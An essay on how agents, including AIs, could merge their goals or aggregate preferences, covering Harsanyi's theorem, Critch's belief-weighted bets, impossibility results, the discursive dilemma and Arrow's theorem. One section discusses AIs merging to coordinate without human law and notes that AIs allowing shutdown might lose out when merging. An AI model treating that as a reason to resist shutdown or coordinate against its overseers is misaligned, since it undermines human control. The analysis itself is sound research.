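The group can avoid this by choosing a whole policy at the start and keeping to it. Defenders of geometric aggregation accept that the group should then count B's chance of winning even though B lost. They hold that a fair group considers how well each member would have done if things had turned out differently. But the group then needs a commitment that stops it from applying its formula a second time.

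The problem isn't limited to coin tosses. Suppose either a morning slot or an afternoon slot will come free tomorrow, with equal probability, and only one agent can use it. The morning slot is worth 1 to A and 0.2 to B, and the afternoon slot is worth 0.2 to A and 1 to B. If the group waits to see which slot appears before maximising the product, it tosses a coin to decide who gets the slot. Each agent then expects 0.5 if its preferred slot appears and 0.1 if the other one does, an average of 0.3. If the group instead plans ahead, it gives a morning slot to A and an afternoon slot to B, and each agent expects 0.5, so both are worse off when the group decides late. But if the group plans ahead and then recalculates when the morning slot appears, it will prefer to toss a coin after all.

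A group that maximises an equally weighted sum chooses the better plan at either time. The expected sum is an average of the sums in each case, so the group maximises it by doing the best it can in each case. The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that an efficient rule can make the timing of the decision irrelevant in every problem only if it maximises a weighted sum.

The two methods are closer when the group commits to a policy at the outset. By Critch's result, the policy with the largest product at that point also maximises a weighted sum for some weights. If the group follows that policy to the end, it behaves like a sum-maximiser whose members used the product to choose the weights and to decide when to toss coins. Geometric aggregation therefore works well for writing the merger agreement, but is much less suitable as a formula for the successor to apply afresh to each decision.

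Some critics see no need for the product. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, a post replying to Garrabrant's ideas, points out that utility functions already include attitudes to risk. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to its share doesn't prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of the whole, so it is odd to impose the half on it for its own protection. This argument works well when the agents can divide the resource. Even without the product, B's square-root utility means that maximizing an equally weighted sum gives B a quarter of the machine. The argument doesn't help with an indivisible slot, because an agent's expected utility is always proportional to its chance of getting the slot, however risk-averse it is.

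The product also needs zero points, and Garrabrant offers only suggestions for finding them. If the zero point is the disagreement point, agents can shift it by making threats, as they can under Nash's solution.

### Overruling unanimous members

A group can also keep expected utility theory for its own choices but drop the third condition of Harsanyi's theorem. It will then sometimes overrule its members even when they agree. This appeals to people who care about how equal the agents end up rather than how equal their chances were. The table below shows scores for three lotteries over A's and B's jobs.

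| Lottery | Sum of expected utilities | Product of expected utilities | Expected value of the lower utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's job runs for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin decides whose job runs | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A coin decides whether both run or neither | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The product rewards equal chances, the rule in the last column rewards equal results, and the sum rewards neither. The rule in the last column violates the third condition because it scores the last two lotteries differently, even though both agents are indifferent between them.

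A common version of this approach applies a function to each member's utility that gives less weight to gains at higher levels, adds up the results, and takes the expected value. *Assessing risky social situations* calls the resulting violation of unanimity extreme and hard to justify, because the group can reject an option that every member prefers even when no inequality could arise. Suppose the function is a square root, and A and B can either have a utility of 0.49 each for certain or share a gamble that gives both of them 1 or both of them 0 with equal probability. Both prefer the gamble, which is worth 0.5 to each. But the group scores the certain outcome at 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 and the gamble at 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, so it refuses the gamble, even though A and B would be equal either way.

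A government might defend overruling its citizens in some such cases, but agents deciding whether to merge have little reason to build a successor that rejects plans they all prefer.

### Is it a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi believed he had found a new foundation for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed in 1977 and 1986. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), he argued that Harsanyi's theorems are hardly relevant to utilitarianism. John Weymark developed the same doubt in a 1991 essay.

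The utilities in the theorem, however, represent preferences over lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose each agent's welfare equals its share of the computing time, and the square root in B's utility function reflects only its aversion to risk. Total welfare is then the same for every division, but an equally weighted sum of utilities is highest when A gets three quarters of the machine. Maximising the sum of utilities is therefore not the same as maximising total welfare. We could also describe the group as maximising A's welfare plus the square root of B's, which is not a utilitarian goal.

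In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Anthony DiGiovanni raises the related problem of whose preferences should count. He doubts that most utilitarians would feel a moral duty to make paperclips if 99.99% of all agents wanted them, apart from strategic reasons for cooperating with those agents. Caspar Oesterheld replies that economists who write about social choice usually use "utilitarianism" to refer to satisfying preferences, while philosophers more often use it to refer to happiness.

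Even so, a merger is just as useful to the agents that take part, because they want a successor that pursues their goals efficiently, whether or not those goals concern welfare. Sen's objection applies when someone uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that the merged goal is good.

### What a weighted sum can lose

Dai gave another example, in which each AI has inherited only part of what people value. Suppose people rate a happy and varied future at 100, a happy but boring one at 10, and any unhappy future at 0. Alice builds an AI that values only happiness, and Bob builds one that values only avoiding boredom. The two AIs then merge their values with equal weights.

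| Future | Human values | Merged goal |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and varied | 100 | 100 |
| Happy but boring | 10 | 50 |
| Unhappy but varied | 0 | 50 |
| Unhappy and boring | 0 | 0 |

The merged AI will bring about the best future if it can do so for certain, but when it can't, it may choose badly by human values. Given a choice between endless boring happiness for certain and a gamble with a 49% chance of the best future and a 51% chance of the worst, it would choose the boring happiness, because it scores that at 50 and the gamble at 49. By human values, the gamble is almost five times as good. The merged AI would even accept an unhappy but varied future instead of the gamble. People value happiness and variety much more together than apart, and no weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utility functions can represent that.

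More participants can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose a good future has to meet four requirements. One AI values only futures that meet all four, and four others each leave out a different one. A future that meets only three requirements satisfies just one of the five AIs, so it scores 20 out of 100 under the merged goal. But if the four flawed AIs all leave out the same requirement, a future that fails only that requirement satisfies those four AIs and scores 80.

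Multiplying the utilities doesn't reliably solve this either. Boring happiness then scores 1 × 0 = 0, which is close to what it should score. But a coin toss between boring happiness and varied misery gives each AI an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores 0.25. An even chance of the best future or the worst one also scores 0.25, though people would rate it ten times as high as the first gamble.

### Could trained networks merge?

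Dai's proposal is simplest for an AI whose utility function exists as a separate piece of code. Today's AI models are trained neural networks, and nobody wrote their goals down. Averaging two networks' parameters doesn't generally average their goals, because a network's behaviour isn't proportional to its parameters.

Two AIs might instead extract the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of the two scores. This assumes that each network has such a part and that the part still works outside the network. The problem of units also returns, because if one network's scores vary ten times as much as the other's, they would dominate an equally weighted average. Each agent would therefore have to inspect the other's scores before agreeing on weights. The AIs could also skip the extraction and negotiate the successor's design and training, as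 two companies negotiate a plan for a joint venture.

In either case, the agents still have to check the result. Dai thought that verifying a new AI during its construction would be much easier than verifying what code an existing one is running. That is plausible for an explicit utility function, and joint construction makes it harder for one side to tamper with the new system in secret. But if the successor is trained, both sides could watch every step and still learn only what behaviour the training rewarded. A network that served both agents well in training could favour one of them in a new situation, or pursue something that neither wanted. By then, the agents would have handed over their assets. They could transfer them gradually, but as long as each kept enough to act alone, they would still have the enforcement problems that the merger was meant to remove.

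Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, and argued that AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep peace among themselves. This matters for human safety because the economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans could live safely beside much more capable machines if the machines kept that peace through the same laws that protected human property. Merging would also put pressure on developers who want to keep control of their systems. An AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so it would miss out on any advantage from merging.

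Both consequences depend on agents being able to merge reliably and with few resources, which no one has yet shown for trained networks. Owners could also do the merging themselves. Critch imagines two nations jointly deploying one powerful system instead of racing to build rival ones. Both nations could in principle keep the ability to switch it off.

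## What if the agents also disagree about the facts?

Harsanyi's theorem gives a merged agent a single weighted sum to maximise, but only if its members assign the same probabilities to everything that matters. Agents that have seen different data, or learned different things from it, often won't. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) use a cake to illustrate the problem. Alice and Bob own a robot that will look at the cake and then give it all to one of them or half to each. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob 90% sure it is green.

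If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if the cake is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to the split.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't follow that policy. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake, and above 2/3, Alice gets everything. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose based on the colour, but Alice would still never get more than half. At exactly 2/3, Bob would never get more than half. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them with less than 27.

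### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch had already derived the general rule for two parties that build a machine together. The machine receives observations and acts on them for a fixed number of steps. Each party has its own utility function and its own model of how the world works and what the machine will observe, and uses them to calculate a policy's expected utility. As with shared beliefs, the Pareto-optimal policies are those that maximise a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, for some weights w_A and w_B.

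Critch then turns the sum into a problem for a single agent. In this problem, a coin is tossed before the machine starts, and the machine never sees the result. With probability w_A, the world works as A believes and the machine's payoff is A's utility. Otherwise, the world works as B believes and the payoff is B's utility. A policy's expected payoff is therefore w_A times the utility A expects from it plus w_B times the utility B expects, so the policies that maximize this payoff are the Pareto-optimal policies for the two real parties.

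An agent in that world would treat each observation as evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, its odds after a series of observations o would be w_A P_A(o) to w_B P_B(o), where P_A(o) is the probability that A's model gave to those observations, given the machine's actions. At each step, the machine should therefore choose the action that maximises

w_A P_A(o) × E_A + w_B P_B(o) × E_B

Here E_A is the utility that A would expect from the action after seeing the same observations, and E_B is the same for B. We can find the whole policy by working backwards from the last step. The machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and shifts weight towards the party that predicted the observations better. If the parties have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal, so the weights stay constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

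Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and their successor will check tomorrow's electricity price before dividing the machine's time. A thinks the price will rise with probability 0.8, and B thinks the probability is 0.2. The price doesn't affect either agent's utility. If it rises, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 once we scale them to add up to 1. If a second event then occurred that A had also given a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, the weights would become 0.94 and 0.06.

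With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the successor gives A 98.4% of the machine. If the price doesn't rise, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and B gets the whole machine. Before the price is known, A expects 0.8 × 0.984 = 0.788, and B expects 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.825. If the weights had stayed equal, A would have got 0.75 and B 0.5, so both prefer weights that change.

### A bet on the machine's observations

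Critch interprets this rule as a way of settling bets. Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year makes no difference to either person's plans, but it matters to whoever has to pay out the money. A and B bet influence over their successor instead of money. The machine's policy isn't yet Pareto optimal if it could settle any further bet that both would accept.

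The imaginary coin is only a device in the proof, and a good forecast of electricity prices is no evidence that A's goals are better than B's. Critch also considers taking the coin literally, as a hidden fact about which utility function is correct. On that reading, the machine would seem to learn moral truths by watching the world.

A party can lose nearly all its influence through these bets. If A won ten bets in a row at the odds above, B's weight would fall below one in a million. B would have agreed to these terms at the start because it expected to win. It may change its mind after losing, and Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties still uphold them once the bets are settled.

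The theorem also assumes common knowledge, meaning that both parties know the policy and each other's beliefs, each knows that the other knows, and so on, and neither wants to revise its beliefs. Without this assumption, A should be wary of betting. If B is confident because it has seen the supplier's price list, A should change its own estimate instead. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that agents who start from the same prior probabilities can't have common knowledge that their estimates differ. Any disagreement left for the machine to settle must therefore come from different priors. If one party knows more, Critch suggests that the other might give up some weight in exchange for the information, but the theorem doesn't cover such trades.

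### A trial on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the rule as it crosses a grid representing a frozen lake. One owner wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes it slips on one move in five.

In a run where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the odds in favour of the first owner by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and after eight successes the agent turned towards goal 1. In a run on slippery ice, the first move failed. The first owner had given this a probability of 0, so that owner's weight dropped permanently to 0 and the agent went to goal 2. An owner that wants to keep any influence should therefore avoid treating anything as impossible.

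Desai and colleagues also worried that a losing owner might want to stop cooperating. They used simulations to estimate what the loser would expect at each step. In the first run, the second owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. By then the agent was already well on its way, but neither owner in the experiment could stop it.

The machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) published reviews with the paper. One reviewer doubted that people would accept a lopsided Pareto-optimal outcome over a fairer one. Another objected to the term "reinforcement learning", since the agent calculates its policy from models it already has. This second reviewer liked that owners benefit from supplying a model that predicts well, and thought this would prevent cheating.

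In the electricity example, A can still gain by misreporting its beliefs. Suppose A believes the probability of a price rise is 0.8 but claims it is 0.5. The successor then gives A 96% of the machine if the price rises and 36% if it doesn't. By A's real beliefs, this is worth 0.84, more than the 0.788 it would expect from being honest. By hiding part of the disagreement, A makes a smaller bet and keeps a good share of the machine even if it is wrong. Critch lists getting agents to report their beliefs honestly among the problems his theorem leaves open.

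### One set of beliefs and one set of values

A machine that follows Critch's rule has unusual values. With equal weights in the cake example, it behaves like an agent that considers both colours equally likely, but cares nine times as much about Alice as about Bob if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green. We might prefer a group agent that combines its members' beliefs into one view of the facts and separately combines their values into one utility function.

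Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that a group can't combine its members' beliefs and values separately in any useful way. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. If all members have the same belief, the group must have it too. The group's decisions must also always be Pareto optimal. The only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member.

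In the cake example, some choices affect only Alice, such as the choice between a small slice for her if the cake is red and a larger one if it is green. Bob doesn't mind which she gets, so the group should choose as she would. If the group gives her utility any weight, it must be 90% sure that the cake is red to match her choice in every such case. Likewise, for choices that affect only Bob, it must be 90% sure that the cake is green. It can't hold both beliefs, so it has to give one of their utilities no weight.

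The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved a similar result in 1995, using Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which each agent has its own subjective probabilities. When members' beliefs and values both differ, a group that maximises expected utility generally can't respect all their unanimous preferences unless one member dictates. These results don't apply to Critch's machine because its values depend on its owners' beliefs.

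### Agreement for opposite reasons

Another response is to question whether the group should always respect unanimous preferences. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to dying and 0 to calling off the duel, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Each is at least 85% sure he will win, so both want to fight, but their average utility is −2 whoever wins. They agree only because they hold contradictory beliefs about who will win, which offset their opposite wishes about who should.

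Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident it will win.

The bet on the cake is also a case of spurious unanimity. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while an even split produces 40. Anyone who cared equally about Alice and Bob would choose the split, whatever they believed about the cake. An arbitrator has good reason to refuse the bet because it knows that at least one of them is badly mistaken. But Alice and Bob each expect to do better from the bet, so if they can choose their own robot, they will want one that takes it.

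Gilboa and colleagues keep a weaker condition that applies only to lotteries, which they define as options where all members agree on the probability of every event that affects the outcome. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

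The proof starts with an event that every member considers as likely as not. Every member is indifferent between a bet that gives outcome A if the event happens and outcome B otherwise, and the same bet with the outcomes swapped. The group must then be indifferent too, so if it values A and B differently, it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues assume that events can be divided as finely as we like, which lets them extend this result to all other probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem, applied to the lotteries, then shows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

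With equal weights, the group would give a red cake a probability of 0.5 and choose the split. It would also reject the duel, although Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to approve of the duel, not that it shouldn't take place.

### Averaging beliefs as they change

One drawback of averaging, as Dietrich (2021) points out in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, is that a group that averages its members' probabilities won't update them by Bayes' rule. In his version of the duel, the group's average probabilities are 0.5 that the first man is stronger, 0.1 that the second is stronger, and 0.4 that the second has a better weapon. Everyone then learns that there is no better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the first man's chance of winning should become 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. But if each man updates his own beliefs and the group then averages them, the result is 0.72.

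In this version, the group's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if he loses. The duel is worth 0.08 if his chance of winning is 0.83, but −0.19 if it is 0.72. The group would plan to allow the duel if there turned out to be no weapon, but would then forbid it after learning there was none.

Dietrich avoids this by multiplying the members' probabilities instead of adding them, after raising each to a power that serves as that member's weight. The products are then scaled to add up to 1. An observation multiplies each member's probabilities by the same likelihoods, so the group gets the same result whether it updates before or after combining them. Assuming continuity, a very weak unanimity condition and more than two possible states of the world, Dietrich proves that rational updating requires this rule for beliefs and a weighted sum for utilities.

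Dietrich's unanimity condition applies only when members agree on the probability of every event. He thinks the condition that Gilboa and colleagues use can still allow spurious unanimity, because two people may reach the same probability for one event from contradictory beliefs about others. His rule keeps the weights on members' utilities fixed, so Alice and Bob give up the bet they both want, and in return the group has a single, stable view of the facts.

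A group could also keep a set of probabilities instead of settling on one, and prefer one option to another only if it is better under all of them. For example, a group that cares equally about Alice and Bob would choose the split under every probability of a red cake. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon proved in 2016 that with a weaker unanimity condition, each probability function in the group's set must be an average of its members' functions. But suspending judgement doesn't remove the conflict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a requirement that the group may rate one option at least as high as another only if some member does. Under this requirement and the usual unanimity condition, a group can respect all its members only if they share a single set of probabilities.

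### Voting on the facts

Agents often have to decide whether a statement is true rather than how likely it is. Suppose three agents may delete an old server's files only if the backup is complete (p) and the server is idle (q).

| Agent | Backup complete (p) | Server idle (q) | Both (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

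Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. They wanted a rule that treats all agents alike and turns every combination of consistent judgements into a complete and consistent set of group judgements. The rule must also decide each statement only from the agents' judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement. No rule meets all these conditions if the statements include p, q and "p and q", along with their negations. The theorem resembles Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining rankings.

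The table is enough to prove it for three agents. Under these conditions, whether the group accepts a statement can depend only on how many agents accept it. Two agents accept p and one accepts "not p", and the group must accept exactly one of these statements. So either two votes are enough and one is not, or one vote is enough and two are not. In the first case, the group accepts p and q but rejects "p and q". In the second, it accepts "p and q" but rejects p.

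To escape the theorem, the agents have to give up one of its conditions. They could vote only on p and q and use the results to decide about the files, which would lead them to delete them. If they voted only on whether to delete the files, they would keep them, and the group would have no official view on p or q. Because the choice of procedure decides the outcome, agents may fight over it. Voting on p and q also gives B a reason to lie. If B said that the backup was incomplete, the group would reject p and keep the files, as B wants.

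Alternatively, the group could accept only what everyone accepts, but in this example it would have no view on anything. One agent could also decide for all three. Majority judgements are consistent without these sacrifices if the agents can be lined up so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. With an odd number of agents, the majority then agrees with the agent in the middle. A, B and C can't be lined up this way.

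The dilemma also disappears if the group averages probabilities. If we count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the averages are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for p and q together, which are consistent. The group still has to decide how high the probability must be before it deletes the files.

Voting on premises can even overrule a unanimous group. If there is a third requirement, that the owner has approved the deletion, and each agent doubts a different one of the three, every requirement passes by two votes to one. The group then deletes the files although all three agents think it shouldn't. They agree on the decision but for different reasons, as the duellists did. If the files belong to the agents, it is hard to justify overruling them. The case for following the premises is stronger if the agents answer to someone else for getting each fact right.

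### Agents made of other agents

An agent in a group may itself be made up of smaller agents. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when a neural network could consist of subagents that all benefit from being combined. They represent each subagent by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes, and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that probability. This matches how developers usually train language models, by maximising the log-probability of the training text. A subagent benefits if its expected utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

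Lee and colleagues prove that averaging subagents' probabilities can never help one subagent without hurting another. Averaging is like choosing a subagent at random and letting it decide, which can be very bad for the others. Multiplying probabilities, as Dietrich does, fails in the same way when there are only two outcomes. The combined probability always lies between the subagents' own probabilities, so the subagent with the stronger preference loses.

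With three or more outcomes, multiplying probabilities can raise every subagent's expected utility. Suppose one subagent gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19. Multiplying with equal weights gives about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Each subagent nearly rules out the other's second choice, so the combination moves probability to the outcome they both like best. Each one's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, whereas averaging would lower it to −0.81.

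For some sets of subagents, no choice of weights benefits all of them. Lee and colleagues also show that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. So an agent's consent to a merger doesn't show that all its subagents are better off.

These gains depend heavily on what the subagents would do alone. Lee and colleagues assume that a subagent on its own produces outcomes at random according to its probabilities. In the example, always choosing the first outcome would give either subagent a utility of −0.22, the highest available to it. A subagent that could do this would gain nothing by joining.

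## Can agents settle the matter by voting?

When three agents voted on whether to delete a server's files, the majority votes contradicted each other even though each agent was consistent. The same can happen when agents vote on what they want. Suppose a shared machine can run only one of three jobs overnight, and agents A, B and C rank the jobs as follows.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
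|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | Z | X |
| C | Z | X | Y |

A and C prefer X to Y, A and B prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X. These majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Whichever job the machine runs, two of the three agents would prefer the same other job.

The agents could vote on two jobs first and then vote between the winner and the third, but whoever sets the order can then choose the result. Z wins if they start with X and Y, X wins if they start with Y and Z, and Y wins if they start with X and Z.

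Three agents can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, if all combinations are equally likely, cycles become more common as voters and options increase, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Some disputes always produce cycles, though, such as the contest for a prize, where some pair of agents could always do better under a different division.

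### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, an economist, asked whether any other rule could turn the agents' rankings into a group ranking without such trouble. He published his answer in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern form of his conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings the agents could have.
2. Transitive group ranking: the rule always ranks the options from best to worst, possibly with ties but never in a cycle.
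3. Unanimity: if every agent prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each agent ranks X against Y.
5. No dictator: there is no agent whose preference between two options always becomes the group's preference, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair meets all of them except the second.

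The proof below is built on Condorcet's cycle and follows *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024). It assumes that neither the agents nor the group ever rank two options as equal. By independence, the group's choice between X and Y depends only on which agents prefer X to Y.

First, a coalition that prevails on one pair against everyone else prevails on every pair. Suppose the group ranks X above Y when the coalition's members prefer X and all the other agents prefer Y. Now suppose the members rank the options X, Y, Z and the others rank them Y, Z, X. The group still ranks X above Y, and by unanimity it ranks Y above Z, so it must rank X above Z. Only the coalition prefers X to Z, so it prevails on that pair too. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. We can call such a coalition decisive. If a coalition isn't decisive, the agents outside it are, because the group has to side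 with one or the other.

Next, take a decisive coalition that contains no smaller decisive coalition. One must exist, because unanimity makes all the agents together decisive. Suppose it has at least two members. Split it into two parts, and give the first part A's ranking from the table, the second part C's, and everyone outside the coalition B's. The whole coalition prefers X to Y, so the group ranks X above Y. Only the second part prefers Z to Y, and that part isn't decisive, so the group ranks Y above Z. Only the first part prefers X to Z, and it isn't decisive either, so the group ranks Z above X. These three rankings form a cycle, so the coalition can have only one member.

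That member is a dictator, meaning it always gets its way. We already know that it prevails when everyone else disagrees with it. Suppose it prefers X to Y and the others are divided. Suppose also that it places Z between X and Y, while everyone else places Z first. It alone prefers X to Z, so the group ranks X above Z. Everyone prefers Z to Y, so the group ranks Z above Y, and therefore X above Y. By independence, the position of Z can't affect how the group ranks X and Y, so the group ranks X above Y wherever the members place Z.

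For three agents, D'Antoni also checks every candidate rule. There are more than 10^168 ways to assign a group ranking to each combination of rankings, but unanimity and independence leave only eight. Three are dictatorships and one is majority voting. Another adopts the minority's preference, and each of the last three reverses one particular agent's preference, unless all three agents agree. Every rule except the dictatorships produces a cycle for some combination of rankings. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends the link between the two results to agents who may be indifferent between options.

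*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) starts from a different consequence of the conditions. If every agent ranks a given option either first or last, the group must also rank it first or last, even if the agents are evenly split. A rule that meets the conditions can't place such a divisive option in the middle, where many people would expect a compromise to put it.

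### How much does the theorem rule out?

With three agents and three options, majority voting gives a transitive ranking in 204 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, and in each of those one option beats both others. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, go too far when they conclude that government by the will of the people is an illusion, because the theorem excludes only a rule that succeeds in every case. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) criticizes axiomatic guarantees in general for a similar reason, since they typically cover the worst case without accounting for how often it occurs.

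The conditions can also fail harmlessly. Suppose two of the three agents are copies of one program and always have the same preferences. Majority voting then never produces a cycle. Each copy counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense because the group always agrees with it, even though it has only one vote.

### Options on a line

Agents don't need a voting rule that works for every combination of rankings if they know their preferences follow a pattern. Suppose five agents vote on how many hours a night to close the machine for maintenance, and their favourite lengths are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 hours. Each agent likes the length less as it moves away from the agent's favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

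Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting gives a transitive ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. Here, that favourite is a 3-hour closure. The agents whose favourites are 1, 2 and 3 hours vote for it over any longer closure, and those whose favourites are 3, 6 and 8 hours vote for it over any shorter one. With an even number of voters, ties can make the ranking intransitive. Hervé Moulin avoids this by adding a fixed ballot from an imaginary voter.

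Morreau points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (2014) that no ordering of the options makes Condorcet's three rankings single-peaked. If three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but each of the three jobs was some agent's last choice. Sen showed in 1966 that a weaker pattern is enough to prevent cycles. For any three options, the agents need only agree that a particular one isn't the best, or isn't the worst, or isn't second.

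This shape is common in disputes over a single quantity but unusual in disputes over several. Agents dividing both processor time and memory, for example, can't arrange their proposals along one line. Discussion may help by focusing voters on one dimension, and evidence from opinion polls that include group deliberation is consistent with this. Even where Black's theorem applies, the result doesn't reflect how much the agents care. The vote still gives 3 hours even if the agent that wants 8 would lose all its data with anything less.

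### Points instead of pairs

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed a rule that violates independence. With three options, each agent gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third, and the group ranks the options by their totals. This ranking can't contain a cycle because it follows the totals. In Condorcet's example, each job gets 3 points, so all three tie.

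Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which an option with no chance of winning changes the winner. Two voters rank the options X, Z, Y, and three rank them Y, X, Z. X gets 7 points, Y gets 6 and Z gets 2, so X wins even though a majority put Y first. All five voters prefer X to Z, but if Z weren't on the ballot, Y would beat X by three votes to two.

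An agent that wanted X could therefore get it by proposing a slightly worse copy of X as a third option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses this weakness because a standard way of training language models on human judgements behaves much like Borda's rule. Agents can also gain by ranking a strong rival to their favourite option lower than their true preferences would place it. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people.

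Borda's rule is defensible here because all five voters ranked X first or second, while two ranked Y last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broadly acceptable options over those with narrower majority support. Gerry Mackie argued in 2003 that Arrow's condition excludes relevant information. Under that condition, the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election could not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot.

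But points are a poor measure of how strongly an agent prefers one option to another, because the difference between two options' scores depends on how many other options the agent ranks between them. Anyone who can add options to the ballot can change that difference.

Most familiar voting rules violate independence, and some do worse than Borda's. Under plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins. If 34% of voters rank the options X, Y, Z, 33% rank them Y, Z, X and 33% rank them Z, Y, X, then X wins, although 66% of voters rank it last.

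### Vetoes and lotteries

The group could also relax the requirement that its ranking be transitive. For example, it could keep strict preference transitive but be allowed to rank X level with Y, and Y level with Z, while preferring X to Z. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if a voting rule of this kind still meets Arrow's conditions on domain, unanimity and independence, it must be an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, some set of agents prevails whenever all its members agree, and each member can stop the group from ranking an option above one that the member prefers.

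If A, B and C are all oligarchs, the three jobs tie and the agents still have no decision. A smaller oligarchy, down to a single dictator, would settle more disputes, but only by ignoring more of the agents.

Giving up unanimity instead is even less attractive, because a ranking fixed in advance that ignores the agents' preferences would meet the other four conditions.

When the options tie or form a cycle, the agents can decide by chance, for example with a maximal lottery. Suppose two players each name an option, and the player whose option would lose a majority vote against the other gives the other player points equal to the winning margin. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability so that a player who chooses at random with those probabilities never loses on average, whatever the opponent names. For the three jobs, the game is the same as rock-paper-scissors, so each job gets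 a probability of 1/3. If one option beats every other, the lottery always selects it.

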